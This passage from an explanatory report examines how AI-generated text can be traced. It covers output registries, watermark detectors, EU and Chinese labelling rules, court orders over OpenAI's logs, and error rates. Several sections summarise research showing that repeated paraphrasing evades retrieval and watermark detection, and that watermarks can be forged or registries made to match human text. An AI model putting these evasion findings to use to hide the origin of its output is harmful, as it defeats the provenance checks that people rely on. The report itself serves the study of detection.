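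C2PA gives a prompt and a starting image as examples of inputs. A web page that a search tool summarizes would also fit the definition, and the tool already has the page's address if it shows a link. Signing that address would make the citation harder to alter, but the forum post's own manifest would help more because it could lead back to the chatbot.

A list of ingredients still wouldn't show which source a particular claim came from. If a summary listed several inputs and only one was a chatbot's answer, a reader would know the chatbot was among the sources, but not whether the sentence they believed came from it.

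## Matching a text against a provider's record of its outputs

A provider with an output registry can check a text using only its words, which it compares with its stored outputs. A manifest, by contrast, has to stay with the text or be found again from it. A registry match can lead to the time the text was generated, the account and the conversation, none of which OpenAI's watermark contains.

### How the search works

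Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) set out the basic method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*:

1. The provider stores every text its system generates.
2. An encoder turns each stored text into a list of numbers, yᵢ, that represents its content.
3. When someone submits a text, the same encoder turns it into another list, y′.
4. The software compares y′ with every yᵢ and keeps the highest similarity score.
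5. If that score is above a threshold, the provider reports a match.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space:

score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

An exact copy scores 1. A lower threshold catches heavier rewrites, but also more human texts that happen to resemble a stored output.

The provider could use exact hashes instead, which are fast and compact but fail if a single comma changes. A third option is word-overlap search, which ranks stored texts by the words they share with the submitted one. BM25, a common version, gives rare words more weight. A word that appears in n of N stored texts has a weight of roughly ln(N/n). An unusual surname found in one text in a million therefore gets a weight of 13.8, six times the 2.3 given to a word found in one text in ten.

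| Submitted text | Exact hash | Word overlap | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Match | Match | Match |
| One word in ten changed | No match | Strong match | Strong match |
| Full paraphrase | No match | Weaker match, mostly on names, numbers and technical terms | Usually a strong match |
| Translation | No match | Names and numbers only | Match if the encoder handles both languages |
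| Someone else's text with the same facts | No match | Possible false match | Likely false match |

Krishna and colleagues used BM25 to find the best candidate, then scored it with F1, described earlier, computed on shared words. The forum post keeps 270 of the answer's 300 words, so it scores 0.90. The search tool's summary could score at most 0.33, even if all 60 of its words came from the answer, because it lacks the answer's other 240 words. An independent full-length text on the same subject might score as high. A provider looking for summaries could measure only the share of the submitted words that appear in the stored text, but then any long stored output on the subject would score highly.

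### Results with 15 million stored outputs

To test the search, Krishna and colleagues built Dipper, the paraphrasing model also used in the WaterPark tests. They trained it on paragraphs from different English translations of the same novels, which say the same thing in different words. One setting controls how much wording Dipper changes, and another controls how much it reorders. Three English teachers and editors rated 60 of its paraphrases, made without reordering, and judged about 81% equivalent or nearly equivalent to the original. At the setting that changes the most wording, the figure was 70%.

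The first experiment used a registry of only 3,000 answers to questions, each about 300 tokens long. Krishna and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of human answers to the same questions matched. With both Dipper settings at their heaviest, matching by word overlap found 97.8% of the paraphrased answers by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and matching by embeddings found 87.7%. A red-green watermark remained detectable in 55.8% of them.

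Word overlap probably beat embeddings, which are designed to capture meaning, because two good answers to the same question mean much the same thing. Their embeddings are close whoever wrote them, so the threshold for a match has to be high. A paraphrase still shares specific names and terms with its source that an independent answer may not.

The second experiment used two registries of 15 million outputs each, one in the style of Project Gutenberg's books and one in the style of Wikipedia. At a 1% false positive rate, matching by word overlap found 97.3% of the paraphrased book texts and 80.4% of the paraphrased Wikipedia texts. In a registry of 2 million outputs, the search found fewer than 25% of paraphrases when it had only their first 20 words. The rate rose with longer excerpts and levelled off at about 50 words.

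So the forum post should be easy to find, and the 25-word feed post probably won't be. The 60-word summary is long enough by this measure, but it is harder to judge because Krishna and colleagues didn't test summaries, and a summary of about 50 words drops most of the details in the passage it covers, while the first 50 words of a paraphrase keep nearly all of them.

Krishna and colleagues' test still appears to be the largest published. Puccetti's (2026) *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study that the European Commission funded but doesn't necessarily endorse, rates logging as the method most resilient to editing, marginally ahead of watermarking. That rating draws on Krishna and colleagues' work, the only logging technique in Puccetti's table of established methods, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

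### Repeated paraphrase and mixed pages

A registry search depends on what the provider has stored, so it makes no difference how human the text sounds. Krishna and colleagues point out that Sadasivan and colleagues' argument, that detection must fail as AI text comes to resemble human text, therefore doesn't apply to a registry.

A more practical weakness is that repeated paraphrasing can hide a text from the search. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased texts up to five times with Dipper. The search still worked well after one round, but after five its accuracy fell to close to 50% when they chose the version of each text that evaded it best. The texts stayed fluent, with only slightly higher perplexity, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a text has kept its meaning. Krishna and colleagues expect repeated paraphrasing to distort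 the meaning too much. If they are right, some of the texts the search missed no longer made the original claims and had less in common with the recorded outputs.

The search also does worse when AI text is a small part of a longer page. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* compared retrieval with watermarking on documents in which only 25% or 10% of the text came from a model. Retrieval had been robust to AI paraphrase, but it did worse than watermarking on these documents because the rest of the text lowered their overall similarity to the stored output. A provider could search for each passage of a forum thread separately, and Krishna and colleagues report that such partial matching works for unedited excerpts. However, each additional search adds another chance of error.

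### False matches in a large registry

Each stored output is a chance for an unrelated text to match by accident. If one comparison gives a false match with probability p, the chance of at least one false match among N outputs is about

1 − e^(−pN)

If a provider has recorded a billion outputs, and an unrelated text has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of falsely matching each of them, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. Keeping that chance at 1% requires lowering the chance of a false match with each output to about one in 100 billion.

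The threshold in the 2023 experiment let 1% of human texts match at least one of 15 million outputs, which implies that p was about one in 1.5 billion. With the same threshold and a billion outputs, about 49% of human texts would match at least one. ChatGPT's registry would be larger still. In *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, Lee (2026) puts the number of logs that OpenAI has preserved at tens of billions, though he also describes 20 million logs as 0.5% of the total, which would make it 4 billion. At 20 billion, nearly every human text would match at least one output.

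The provider would therefore have to raise the threshold as the registry grew, and would miss more paraphrases. Between 1 million and 15 million outputs, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for the book texts and from 90.0% to 80.4% for the Wikipedia texts. If each further 15-fold increase lowered detection by the same number of points, it would be about 95% and 55% at 20 billion outputs, but this extrapolates very far from a small range. Krishna and colleagues think probably only a provider could run the test with even a billion outputs.

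The formula also assumes that every comparison is equally likely to go wrong, but in practice false matches cluster. Thousands of people ask a chatbot why the sky is blue or how to complain about a late delivery. The facts leave little room for variety, and chatbots reuse stock phrases, so the registry fills up with nearly identical answers. A plain explanation of the same facts written by a person will resemble many of them, while an account of a family holiday will resemble hardly any. That may be why the Wikipedia texts did worse than the book texts. The chatbot's answer in the example is probably closer to Wikipedia if it is factual.

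A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated from a formula, but a provider has to estimate a registry's rate by testing it, and test again as the registry grows. Even at a low rate, most matches can be false when few of the texts come from the provider. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) gives an example for watermarks that applies equally to registries. If one in a thousand documents is watermarked, and the detector finds 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, a scan of a million documents gives about 900 true matches and 999 false ones. At the 1% false positive rate used in most of these experiments, there would be nearly 10,000 false matches.

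The most effective remedy is to search less of the registry. Krishna and colleagues suggest filtering by date. If a year's outputs come to a billion and the provider searches only the week before the forum post, N falls to about 19 million. With a p of one in a billion, the chance of a false match drops from 63% to 2%. But the search would miss the answer if the person waited a month to post it.

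An investigation that starts from a suspicious account needs even fewer comparisons. Suppose a provider suspects that one account is being used to write propaganda, and compares the account's 2,000 outputs with 5,000 public posts. That makes 10 million pairs, so at the same p the chance of any false match is 1%. The real chance would be higher if genuine supporters were repeating the same slogans.

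### Matches that are correct but misleading

A provider's record can also contain text written by a human. Language models sometimes reproduce famous passages word for word, and Krishna and colleagues note that the Gettysburg Address would then count as AI-generated. They suggest also searching the model's training data to catch such cases. That wouldn't help someone who asks a chatbot to proofread their own draft, because the draft may not be in the training data. Comparing the output with the prompt would help, if the provider had kept the prompt.

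People could deliberately make the registry match human-written texts. Sadasivan and colleagues report that they could do this easily, and that it reduced the detector's performance to zero. The simplest way would be to have the chatbot repeat a text that someone else wrote.

### Finding the right conversation

Krishna and colleagues counted a success whenever any stored output scored above the threshold, even if it wasn't the one that Dipper had paraphrased, so the detection rates above don't show how often the search found the right conversation. Any such match is enough to identify the provider. But an investigator trying to find the account that generated the text needs the original output, and the chatbot may have given nearly the same answer to thousands of people.

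The forum post should still lead to the right conversation, because few other answers would share 270 of its 300 words in the same order. The summary may fit hundreds of answers equally well, in which case a search would give the investigator a list of accounts, nearly all belonging to people who had nothing to do with the post.

A short text can be traced to its source if it contains enough unusual details. Suppose each detail appears in one stored output in a thousand, independently of the others. Three details would appear together by chance in about one output in a billion, and four in one in a trillion. A 25-word feed post with a name, a place, a year and an exact figure could therefore be traceable. True details aren't independent, though, because everyone who asks a chatbot about the same event gets the same name and year. A figure that the chatbot made up would be a better clue, unless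 it gave everyone the same figure.

### Keeping everyone's conversations

Storage is the smallest obstacle to keeping a record of outputs. In 2023 Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs would take up 5 terabytes a month, about as much as a portable hard disk holds. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because the record works only if the provider keeps private conversations, including those that users want to delete.

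The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text is a good enough reason to override this right temporarily, under the regulation's exceptions for freedom of expression and legal claims. Puccetti argues that storing all outputs would make the right impossible to exercise, and considers this problem harder to solve than the technical ones. Puccetti's objection seems stronger, because an exception for legal claims fits a dispute over particular texts much better than it fits keeping everyone's conversations in case someone asks about one later. A temporary exception also might not help much, since people may want to trace a text months after it was generated.

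In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required the deletion. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the order in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), in which The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The court refused to reconsider or narrow the order a few days later, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025).

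Wang ended the general duty on 9 October, as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI could again delete conversations from 26 September onwards, apart from those of certain agreed accounts, but had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. So OpenAI would have had to keep a copy, in a separate store, of a chatbot answer that an American user deleted in August 2025, but not of one deleted that November.

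Once a registry for tracing exists, outsiders can also ask a court for access to it, as the publishers did with OpenAI's logs. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to give them 20 million logs with identifying details removed. According to Lee, Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but considered them sufficiently protected by the sample size, the removal of personal details and a protective order. He also noted that users had submitted their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

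Even a search that answers only yes or no can reveal private information. An employer could submit an anonymous complaint to find out whether its author had used a chatbot, or test guesses about what a document said. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the number of searches and allowing only trusted users, such as teachers, to make them, and recommend that the provider answer only yes or no. A yes-or-no answer protects other users, but it gives the searcher no more information than OpenAI's watermark detector does. The provider does not disclose the time, account or conversation.

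### Storing fingerprints instead of text

A provider could reduce the risk by deleting the text and keeping only fingerprints. One simple design hashes every run of eight consecutive words. The chatbot's 300-word answer has 293 such runs. If someone changes one word in ten at random, each run has a 43% chance of surviving, so about 126 would still match. To save space, the provider could keep only the hashes divisible by ten, a rule that selects the same runs in any copy. About 29 hashes would remain, of which 12 or 13 would match the forum post. This would still be strong evidence, because unrelated texts seldom share even one run of eight words outside quotations and stock phrases.

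A thorough paraphrase leaves almost no eight-word runs, however, so this design loses the registry's main advantage over a watermark. Shorter runs would survive better but occur more often by chance. Puccetti says researchers haven't studied fingerprints for text because it is hard to extract identifiable features from a passage, and he treats full logs as the practical substitute. The EU code of practice, which makes both methods optional extras, also describes logs as more suitable for text, according to PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

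Fingerprints still carry some of the privacy risks of logs, although Puccetti says they avoid them. Someone who obtained the hashes couldn't read the texts but could test guesses. They might hash "I was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis last year" and look for a match among the hashes of letters the chatbot had drafted. If the provider stored account numbers with the hashes, a match would reveal whose letter it was. Adding a secret key to the hash would stop outsiders from doing this, but not the provider's own staff.

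Embeddings can still match a text after it has been paraphrased, but they reveal more about the original conversations. They are designed to preserve meaning, so anyone with the stored embeddings and the encoder could search for every conversation about a particular illness. With either kind of fingerprint, the provider has deleted the original answer, so a reviewer would have only the score to judge by.

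### Who controls the search

Krishna and colleagues argue that providers have a reason to keep a registry, because it could help them prove in court that their system didn't generate a harmful text. But the other side would have to trust that the registry was complete and that the provider had searched it properly. Publishers suing OpenAI now say that it failed to keep complete records or search them properly. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they asked the court to sanction the company for deleting conversation logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for the publishers' content. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. Whoever is right, outsiders would find it hard to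 verify a provider's statement that a search found nothing.

Puccetti describes a logging system that labels a text as human-written if the search finds no match. This is a mistake, because another provider's system may have generated the text, or someone may have run a model on their own computer, where no provider stores the output. Searching several registries helps only with the first possibility, and it adds false positives. If ten providers each have a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, about 10% of human-written texts will match at least one registry.

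Searching two providers' records could still work where searching one would fail. The search tool's provider may have stored the 60-word summary exactly as its system generated it. The feed post is a cut-down version of that summary, so most of its 25 words should appear in the stored text. If the record also lists the pages that the tool read, it will include the forum post, and the chatbot's provider can then search its own records for that post's 300 words instead of the summary's 60. However, both providers would have to keep these records and agree to search them, and the 25 words would have to be distinctive enough to identify one summary among all the similar ones the tool had generated.

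## Who can check a text, and what the result proves

Tracing the feed post through two providers' records would depend on both companies choosing to keep and search those records. EU law doesn't require that, but since August 2026 it has required providers to mark the text their systems generate.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). The rules also bind companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it, according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content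 take effect* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission says marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable as far as technically feasible", and that providers may take account of cost and the limits of each type of content. Desmarais notes that the law sets no clear benchmark for how well a text watermark has to work. So it is unclear whether a watermark is good enough if it can't be detected in a third of lightly edited texts.

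Most of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published on 10 June 2026. About 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signing is voluntary, but Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains the advantage: signatories can rely on the Code's measures to show that they comply, while other providers must show that their own methods meet the Act. The law firm's summary in Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) includes these rules for text:

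- Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They needn't watermark anything shorter.
- A watermark alone is enough for free-form text, because such text can't carry metadata. Most other content needs at least two kinds of mark.
- Fingerprints and logs of outputs are optional.
- Providers must offer a detector, in principle free of charge.
- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to try each one in turn.

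Under the Code, the chatbot's 400-token answer is long enough to need a watermark, but the search tool's 80-token summary is not. The median Google summary in Pew's data was about 90 tokens, so the Code would exempt at least half of such summaries.

The Act also requires visible labels on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. Whoever publishes the text professionally must add the label, unless a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to Hamit, checking only the spelling and grammar doesn't count as review, and the law doesn't cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If the people in the example were posting as private individuals, neither the forum post nor the feed post would need a label.

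The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems built into very large platforms or search engines. National authorities enforce it for all other systems.

### Which providers mark text

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that support the watermark, including many from before August 2026, across Anthropic's own products and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region, according to *How Claude’s text watermark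 works* (2026).

OpenAI marks much less text. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that the watermark is on by default only for eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in the EU. Companies anywhere that use OpenAI's API can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. Antena 3 reports that OpenAI doesn't currently plan to make the watermark a worldwide rule.

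If the chatbot in the example is ChatGPT and the person who asked the question lives in Boston, the answer has no watermark, even if everyone who reads the forum post is in Berlin. A search tool built on OpenAI's API would mark its summaries only if its developer had turned the watermark on. Developers may have their own duties under the Act, and Anthropic tells companies that build on Claude to assess those duties independently.

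Google already marks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Hamit's report from August describes Google as still developing its marking and detection systems, so how much text it marks may have changed since then. Neither report covers who can test a text for Google's mark. According to Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, many open models, which people can run on their own computers, don't mark their text.

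Access to the text detectors is limited. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and for some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI has started by giving access to approved researchers and expert organisations. Both companies also have public checking tools, but a reader who copies the forum post can't test it with either. Anthropic's tool reads signed metadata in files, and OpenAI's, described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), checks images and audio.

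Even an approved organisation can't use these watermarks to find the account behind a text. Anthropic states that neither its watermark nor the key contains any information about a user, an organisation or a chat, and OpenAI has said much the same about textGrain. The published version of SynthID-Text also carries no number that could identify an account.

News reports in December overstated the change. Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian report from the day after the deadline, warns that students who hand in a chatbot's work are now much more likely to be caught. But a teacher needs access to the right detector, and the first users of OpenAI's detector don't obviously include schools. Lupa.cz also reports detection rates of only 42% to 69% for unedited text in European languages. These rates matter because the EU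 is the only place where OpenAI marks text by default, and most people there don't write in English.

### What a positive or negative result means

Suppose a fact-checker runs OpenAI's detector on 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, 2,000 of which have the watermark. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector finds 1,600 of the 2,000 and wrongly flags 80 of the other 8,000. A flagged passage therefore has a 95% chance of being watermarked (1,600 out of 1,680). If only 100 of the 10,000 have the watermark, the detector finds 80 and wrongly flags 99, and the chance falls to 45%.

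In general, if b is the share of texts with the watermark, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged text is watermarked is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

and the chance that an unflagged text is watermarked is

(1 − d)b / ((1 − d)b + (1 − f)(1 − b))

The table applies these formulas to several detection rates for textGrain, assuming a 1% false positive rate throughout.

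| Text | Detection rate | Flagged text is marked, if 20% are | Flagged text is marked, if 1% are | Unflagged text is marked, if 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 95% | 45% | 5% |
| 400 tokens, one word in ten changed | 66% | 94% | 40% | 8% |
| Lowest rate for a European language, unedited | 42% | 91% | 30% | 13% |
| 400 tokens, up to one word in four changed | 17% | 81% | 15% | 17% |

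When a detector misses most marked texts, a positive result is still informative if marked texts are reasonably common, but a negative result isn't. In the last row, a negative result should lower a checker's suspicion only from 20% to 17%.

The share of texts that carry a watermark is usually the hardest number to know. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of web pages contain AI text, but that figure covers every AI system, and each detector finds only one provider's watermark. If one provider wrote a quarter of that text and had watermarked half of it, 3% of pages would carry its watermark. If the detector caught 80% of those pages, a positive result on a random page would be right about 71% of the time. A fact-checker who already has reason to suspect an account can start from a higher share, but must be able to justify it.

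A stricter threshold makes positive results far more trustworthy. At z > 4, a positive result from textGrain on an unedited 200-token text would be right more than 98% of the time, even if only 1% of texts were marked. But the detector would miss about four out of five marked texts, by the rough calculation given earlier. A newspaper about to name a company should accept those misses. A researcher estimating how much of a platform's text is AI-generated can use a looser threshold, because they can correct the overall estimate using the known error rates.

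Linking the detectors could make false positives more common. Freshfields describes several ways for providers to meet the February deadline, including a shared detector and a public "signpost" in the content that names the right detector. Plain text, unlike an image file, has no obvious place for a signpost, so a shared service might have to run every provider's test. False positives would then add up, as they do across several registries. If ten detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and 1% of texts were marked, a positive result from any of them would be right only about 8% of the time. The providers could avoid this by agreeing on stricter thresholds.

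### What a real watermark leaves open

Even when a text does contain the watermark, that doesn't show who wrote it. Anthropic warns that its watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. Translation is the clearest case, because Claude chooses every word of the new version. A student who writes an essay in Hungarian and has Claude translate it into English will hand in a fully watermarked text, although every idea and example is the student's own.

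Article 50(2) makes an exception for AI that only assists with standard editing. But CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that the exception doesn't forbid a watermark, and considers it reasonable for Anthropic not to separate text that Claude wrote from text it contributed to. That is probably right from an engineering standpoint, since the software marks words as the model generates them and can't be used to determine whose ideas they express. A school or publisher therefore can't treat a positive result as proof that someone broke a rule against AI writing, because the AI may only have edited the text.

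A positive result can also point to the wrong system. Someone may imitate a provider's watermark, for instance to make that provider look responsible for a false story. This can also happen without intent to deceive, when a company trains a model on another model's watermarked output and the new model picks up traces of the pattern. The false positive rate doesn't cover either case, because it describes texts with no connection to the key. A falsely blamed provider could search its logs for the text, if it keeps them.

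### A test against US rules of evidence

US federal judges use the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. They consider whether a method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether experts generally accept it. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, applied these five factors to three watermarks and concluded that none fully met more than two. All three were testable and peer-reviewed, but none had a stable error rate or forensic standards.

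Tamim and Khan tested the red-green scheme, its version with one fixed list, and an open-source implementation of SynthID-Text, using 30 watermarked texts for each. A small language model then paraphrased every text up to 15 times. They discarded paraphrases that strayed too far from the original meaning or changed too little of the wording, which left 846.

The detectors missed 70% to 83% of the texts before any paraphrasing. When a detector had found the original text, paraphrasing removed the watermark every time for the two red-green schemes and 98.3% of the time for SynthID-Text. Although there were 846 runs, these removal rates are based on only 200 paraphrases of 20 texts across the three schemes.

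The miss rates were high because the texts were only 50 tokens long. Tamim and Khan used a threshold of z = 4 for the red-green schemes. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens to exceed that threshold. With the 65% green share of the chatbot's answer, it would average about 32 green tokens, for a z-score of 2.1. The Code doesn't require any watermark on texts this short. The models were also small, with 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters. Tamim and Khan acknowledge that they didn't test Google's own system, and they didn't test textGrain or Anthropic's version of SynthID-Text either. OpenAI's figure of about 20% missed at 200 tokens is a better guide to a deployed watermark, even though it comes from the company selling the system.

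The paraphrase result probably applies to deployed systems. It agrees with Meta's test of AI paraphrase, and Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark tests in which one paraphrase by ChatGPT brought every watermark's detection rate below 30%.

Paraphrasing matters less in court than they suggest, though, because the evidence is the original text's score, and rewording a copy doesn't change that score. They imagine a defence lawyer who discredits the evidence by paraphrasing the prosecution's text and showing that the new version no longer triggers the detector. Paraphrasing explains why a guilty person's text might test negative, but a defendant whose text tested positive needs to know how often the detector flags texts without the watermark.

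Their results for SynthID-Text are more worrying on that question. The detector flagged 10 of 184 unmarked control texts (5.4%), including a sentence commonly used in typing tests. Moving the threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of the verdicts. A language model had paraphrased the controls, which Tamim and Khan describe as human-written, so this wasn't a direct test of human writing. They also used a fixed threshold, whereas a provider could choose one that gives a 1% false positive rate. The two red-green schemes flagged none of 237 controls, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6%.

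Tamim and Khan also scored each watermark out of 60 for its readiness as evidence. The fixed-list scheme scored 40, just enough for a conditional pass, even though its detector had missed 83% of the unedited texts. Tamim and Khan acknowledge that a points system can hide such a failure. The lack of forensic standards is a better reason for a judge to be cautious than these scores, because a court would need to know who set the threshold, how they tested it, and whether another laboratory could repeat the result without the provider's key.

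California's SB 942 appears to cover only images, video and audio, although it has been cited alongside the AI Act as a law that requires watermarking. If it doesn't cover text, a Californian who wants to check a text has to rely on whatever providers do voluntarily or because of EU law.

### Who should be able to run the test

OpenAI gives the detector's limitations as one reason for restricting access, in a statement quoted by Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*. At a 1% false positive rate, a university that tested 10,000 essays with no watermark would flag about 100 honest students, and many of them would struggle to prove that they wrote their own work. Lupa.cz argues that watermarks are useful for measuring AI text in bulk and finding campaigns that post thousands of unedited texts, but not for judging one document, as a teacher, recruiter or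 editor needs to do. Open access would also let people keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared, or refine a fake watermark until the detector accepted it.

On the other hand, Hamit reports that the Commission wants people to be able to determine whether what they see, hear or read is authentic. A mark they can't check doesn't let them do that. The Code partly addresses this by having others check for them. According to Freshfields, it guarantees free access without volume limits to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations, among others. But PLMJ's summary of the Code lists watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable mechanisms and covers access to those separately. OpenAI's first group of users looks narrower than the Code's full list, though that depends on what OpenAI accepts as an "expert organisation".

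Restricting access to the detector doesn't prevent false accusations either, because anyone can buy a style classifier like the one behind the Caine Prize dispute. If an approved organisation accuses a writer because it detected a watermark, the writer may be unable to repeat the test. According to PLMJ, the Code lets a detector export a signed result with a hash of the text and a time-stamp. The writer could use that record to confirm which text the organisation tested and when, but not whether the result was right.

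Public access to the detector would help less with text that reaches people second-hand than its supporters might expect. The forum post is long enough for a useful test if the chatbot marked it, but the summary and the feed post are too short to test reliably. There is a stronger case for giving the detector to every newsroom and fact-checker on the Code's list, because they can trace a short post back to a longer version before testing it, use a threshold much stricter than 1%, and look for other evidence before they name anyone.

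## What feeds, AI summaries and human retelling do to wording and source

A fact-checker who starts from the 25-word feed post has to find the 300-word forum post before a watermark test is worth running. How hard that is depends on what each intermediary did to the wording and whether it named its source.

### Feeds

Feeds rarely change a post's wording. When someone presses a repost button, the platform shows the same post again, usually with the first account's name attached, so readers can still see the immediate source. That name can get lost when people copy the text by hand or post a screenshot, because the new post appears under their own name. The reader in the example sees the name of the account that posted the 25 words and may well take it for the source.

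Feeds also show only the start of long posts. If a feed previews the first 280 characters of the 300-word forum post, readers see about 47 words and have to click to see a closing line such as "I got this from a chatbot". A tester can still open the whole post, but someone who copies only the preview passes on about 62 tokens, without the closing line.

Feed ranking does not change a post's wording, but it separates the post from its surroundings. A reader may see a claim and never see the reply in which someone asked where it came from.

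### China's labelling rules

China has tried to make platforms keep information about a post's origin attached to it. Four government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued labelling rules in March 2025 that took effect on 1 September. Mok (2025) writes in *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* that services that spread content online must verify AI labels.

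China requires companies whose systems generate content to add a visible label and a hidden one in the metadata. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) explains that the visible label on a text can be as small as the letters "AI" in superscript. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The rules also forbid tampering with labels.

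If everyone in the example were in China and followed the rules, the reader would learn that AI had been involved at every written step. The EU requires less, since private individuals there don't have to label either post. But a label that reads "AI" doesn't show which system wrote the text. A hidden label can hold more information, but it is attached to a file and is lost when someone pastes the words into a forum. Tracing text therefore depends almost entirely on the visible label. If the person who posts the answer deletes that label and doesn't declare that AI was used, the platform can only guess from the style.

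There is little evidence of how well this works for text. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Qingyan, a chatbot from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now shows an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to any text that users copy. (This detail comes from a digest that Caixin Global labels as AI-generated.) The disclaimer is sensible because, unlike the on-screen notice, it goes wherever the user pastes the answer. But anyone can easily delete it, and an AI summariser would probably leave it out.

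Caixin Global names DeepSeek, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the companies that have introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. But a list of measures doesn't show how many AI-written posts carry the right label. To measure that, someone would have to post texts of known origin and count the labels readers see.

### A summary with a watermark of its own

The search tool writes new text based on the forum post and other pages. If its provider watermarks that text, a detector will attribute it to the search tool, not the chatbot.

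Suppose provider A runs the chatbot and provider B runs the search tool. Each uses its own key and a red-green watermark with four-token windows and a 65% green share. As in the earlier calculation, the 80-token summary copies half its tokens from the chatbot's answer in five short runs. That leaves A's watermark with an average z of about 0.7. B's watermark covers the whole summary and averages 2.7, if the copying doesn't weaken it. A fact-checker runs both detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate. A's detector then flags about 5% of such summaries and B's about 64%, which gives these results:

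| Watermarks found | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| B only | 61% |
| Neither | 34% |
| Both | 3% |
| A only | 2% |

The most common result is B alone, which is correct because B's system wrote the 60 words. Someone who wants the original error fixed would still contact the wrong company. B could stop its tool from using the forum post, but the chatbot would keep giving the same answer. A better watermark for B wouldn't help, because even if B's detector never missed, the fact-checker would find B alone 95% of the time.

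These figures overstate A's detection rate, because they assume all the copied wording came from one page. If only two of the five runs came from the chatbot's answer, A's detector would flag about 2% of summaries, barely above its false positive rate. B may also leave the summary unmarked, since the EU code exempts free-form text this short. Both detectors will then usually find nothing.

The feed post is even harder to trace. If its 25 words are one unbroken passage from the summary, B's detector identifies them about 23% of the time, and there is almost nothing left for A's detector to identify.

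### Whether AI answers credit the right source

With A's watermark gone, the search tool's link is the best route back to the forum post. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is one of the largest checks of how well AI tools credit their sources. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

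They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* describes these as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems were less common, at 20%.

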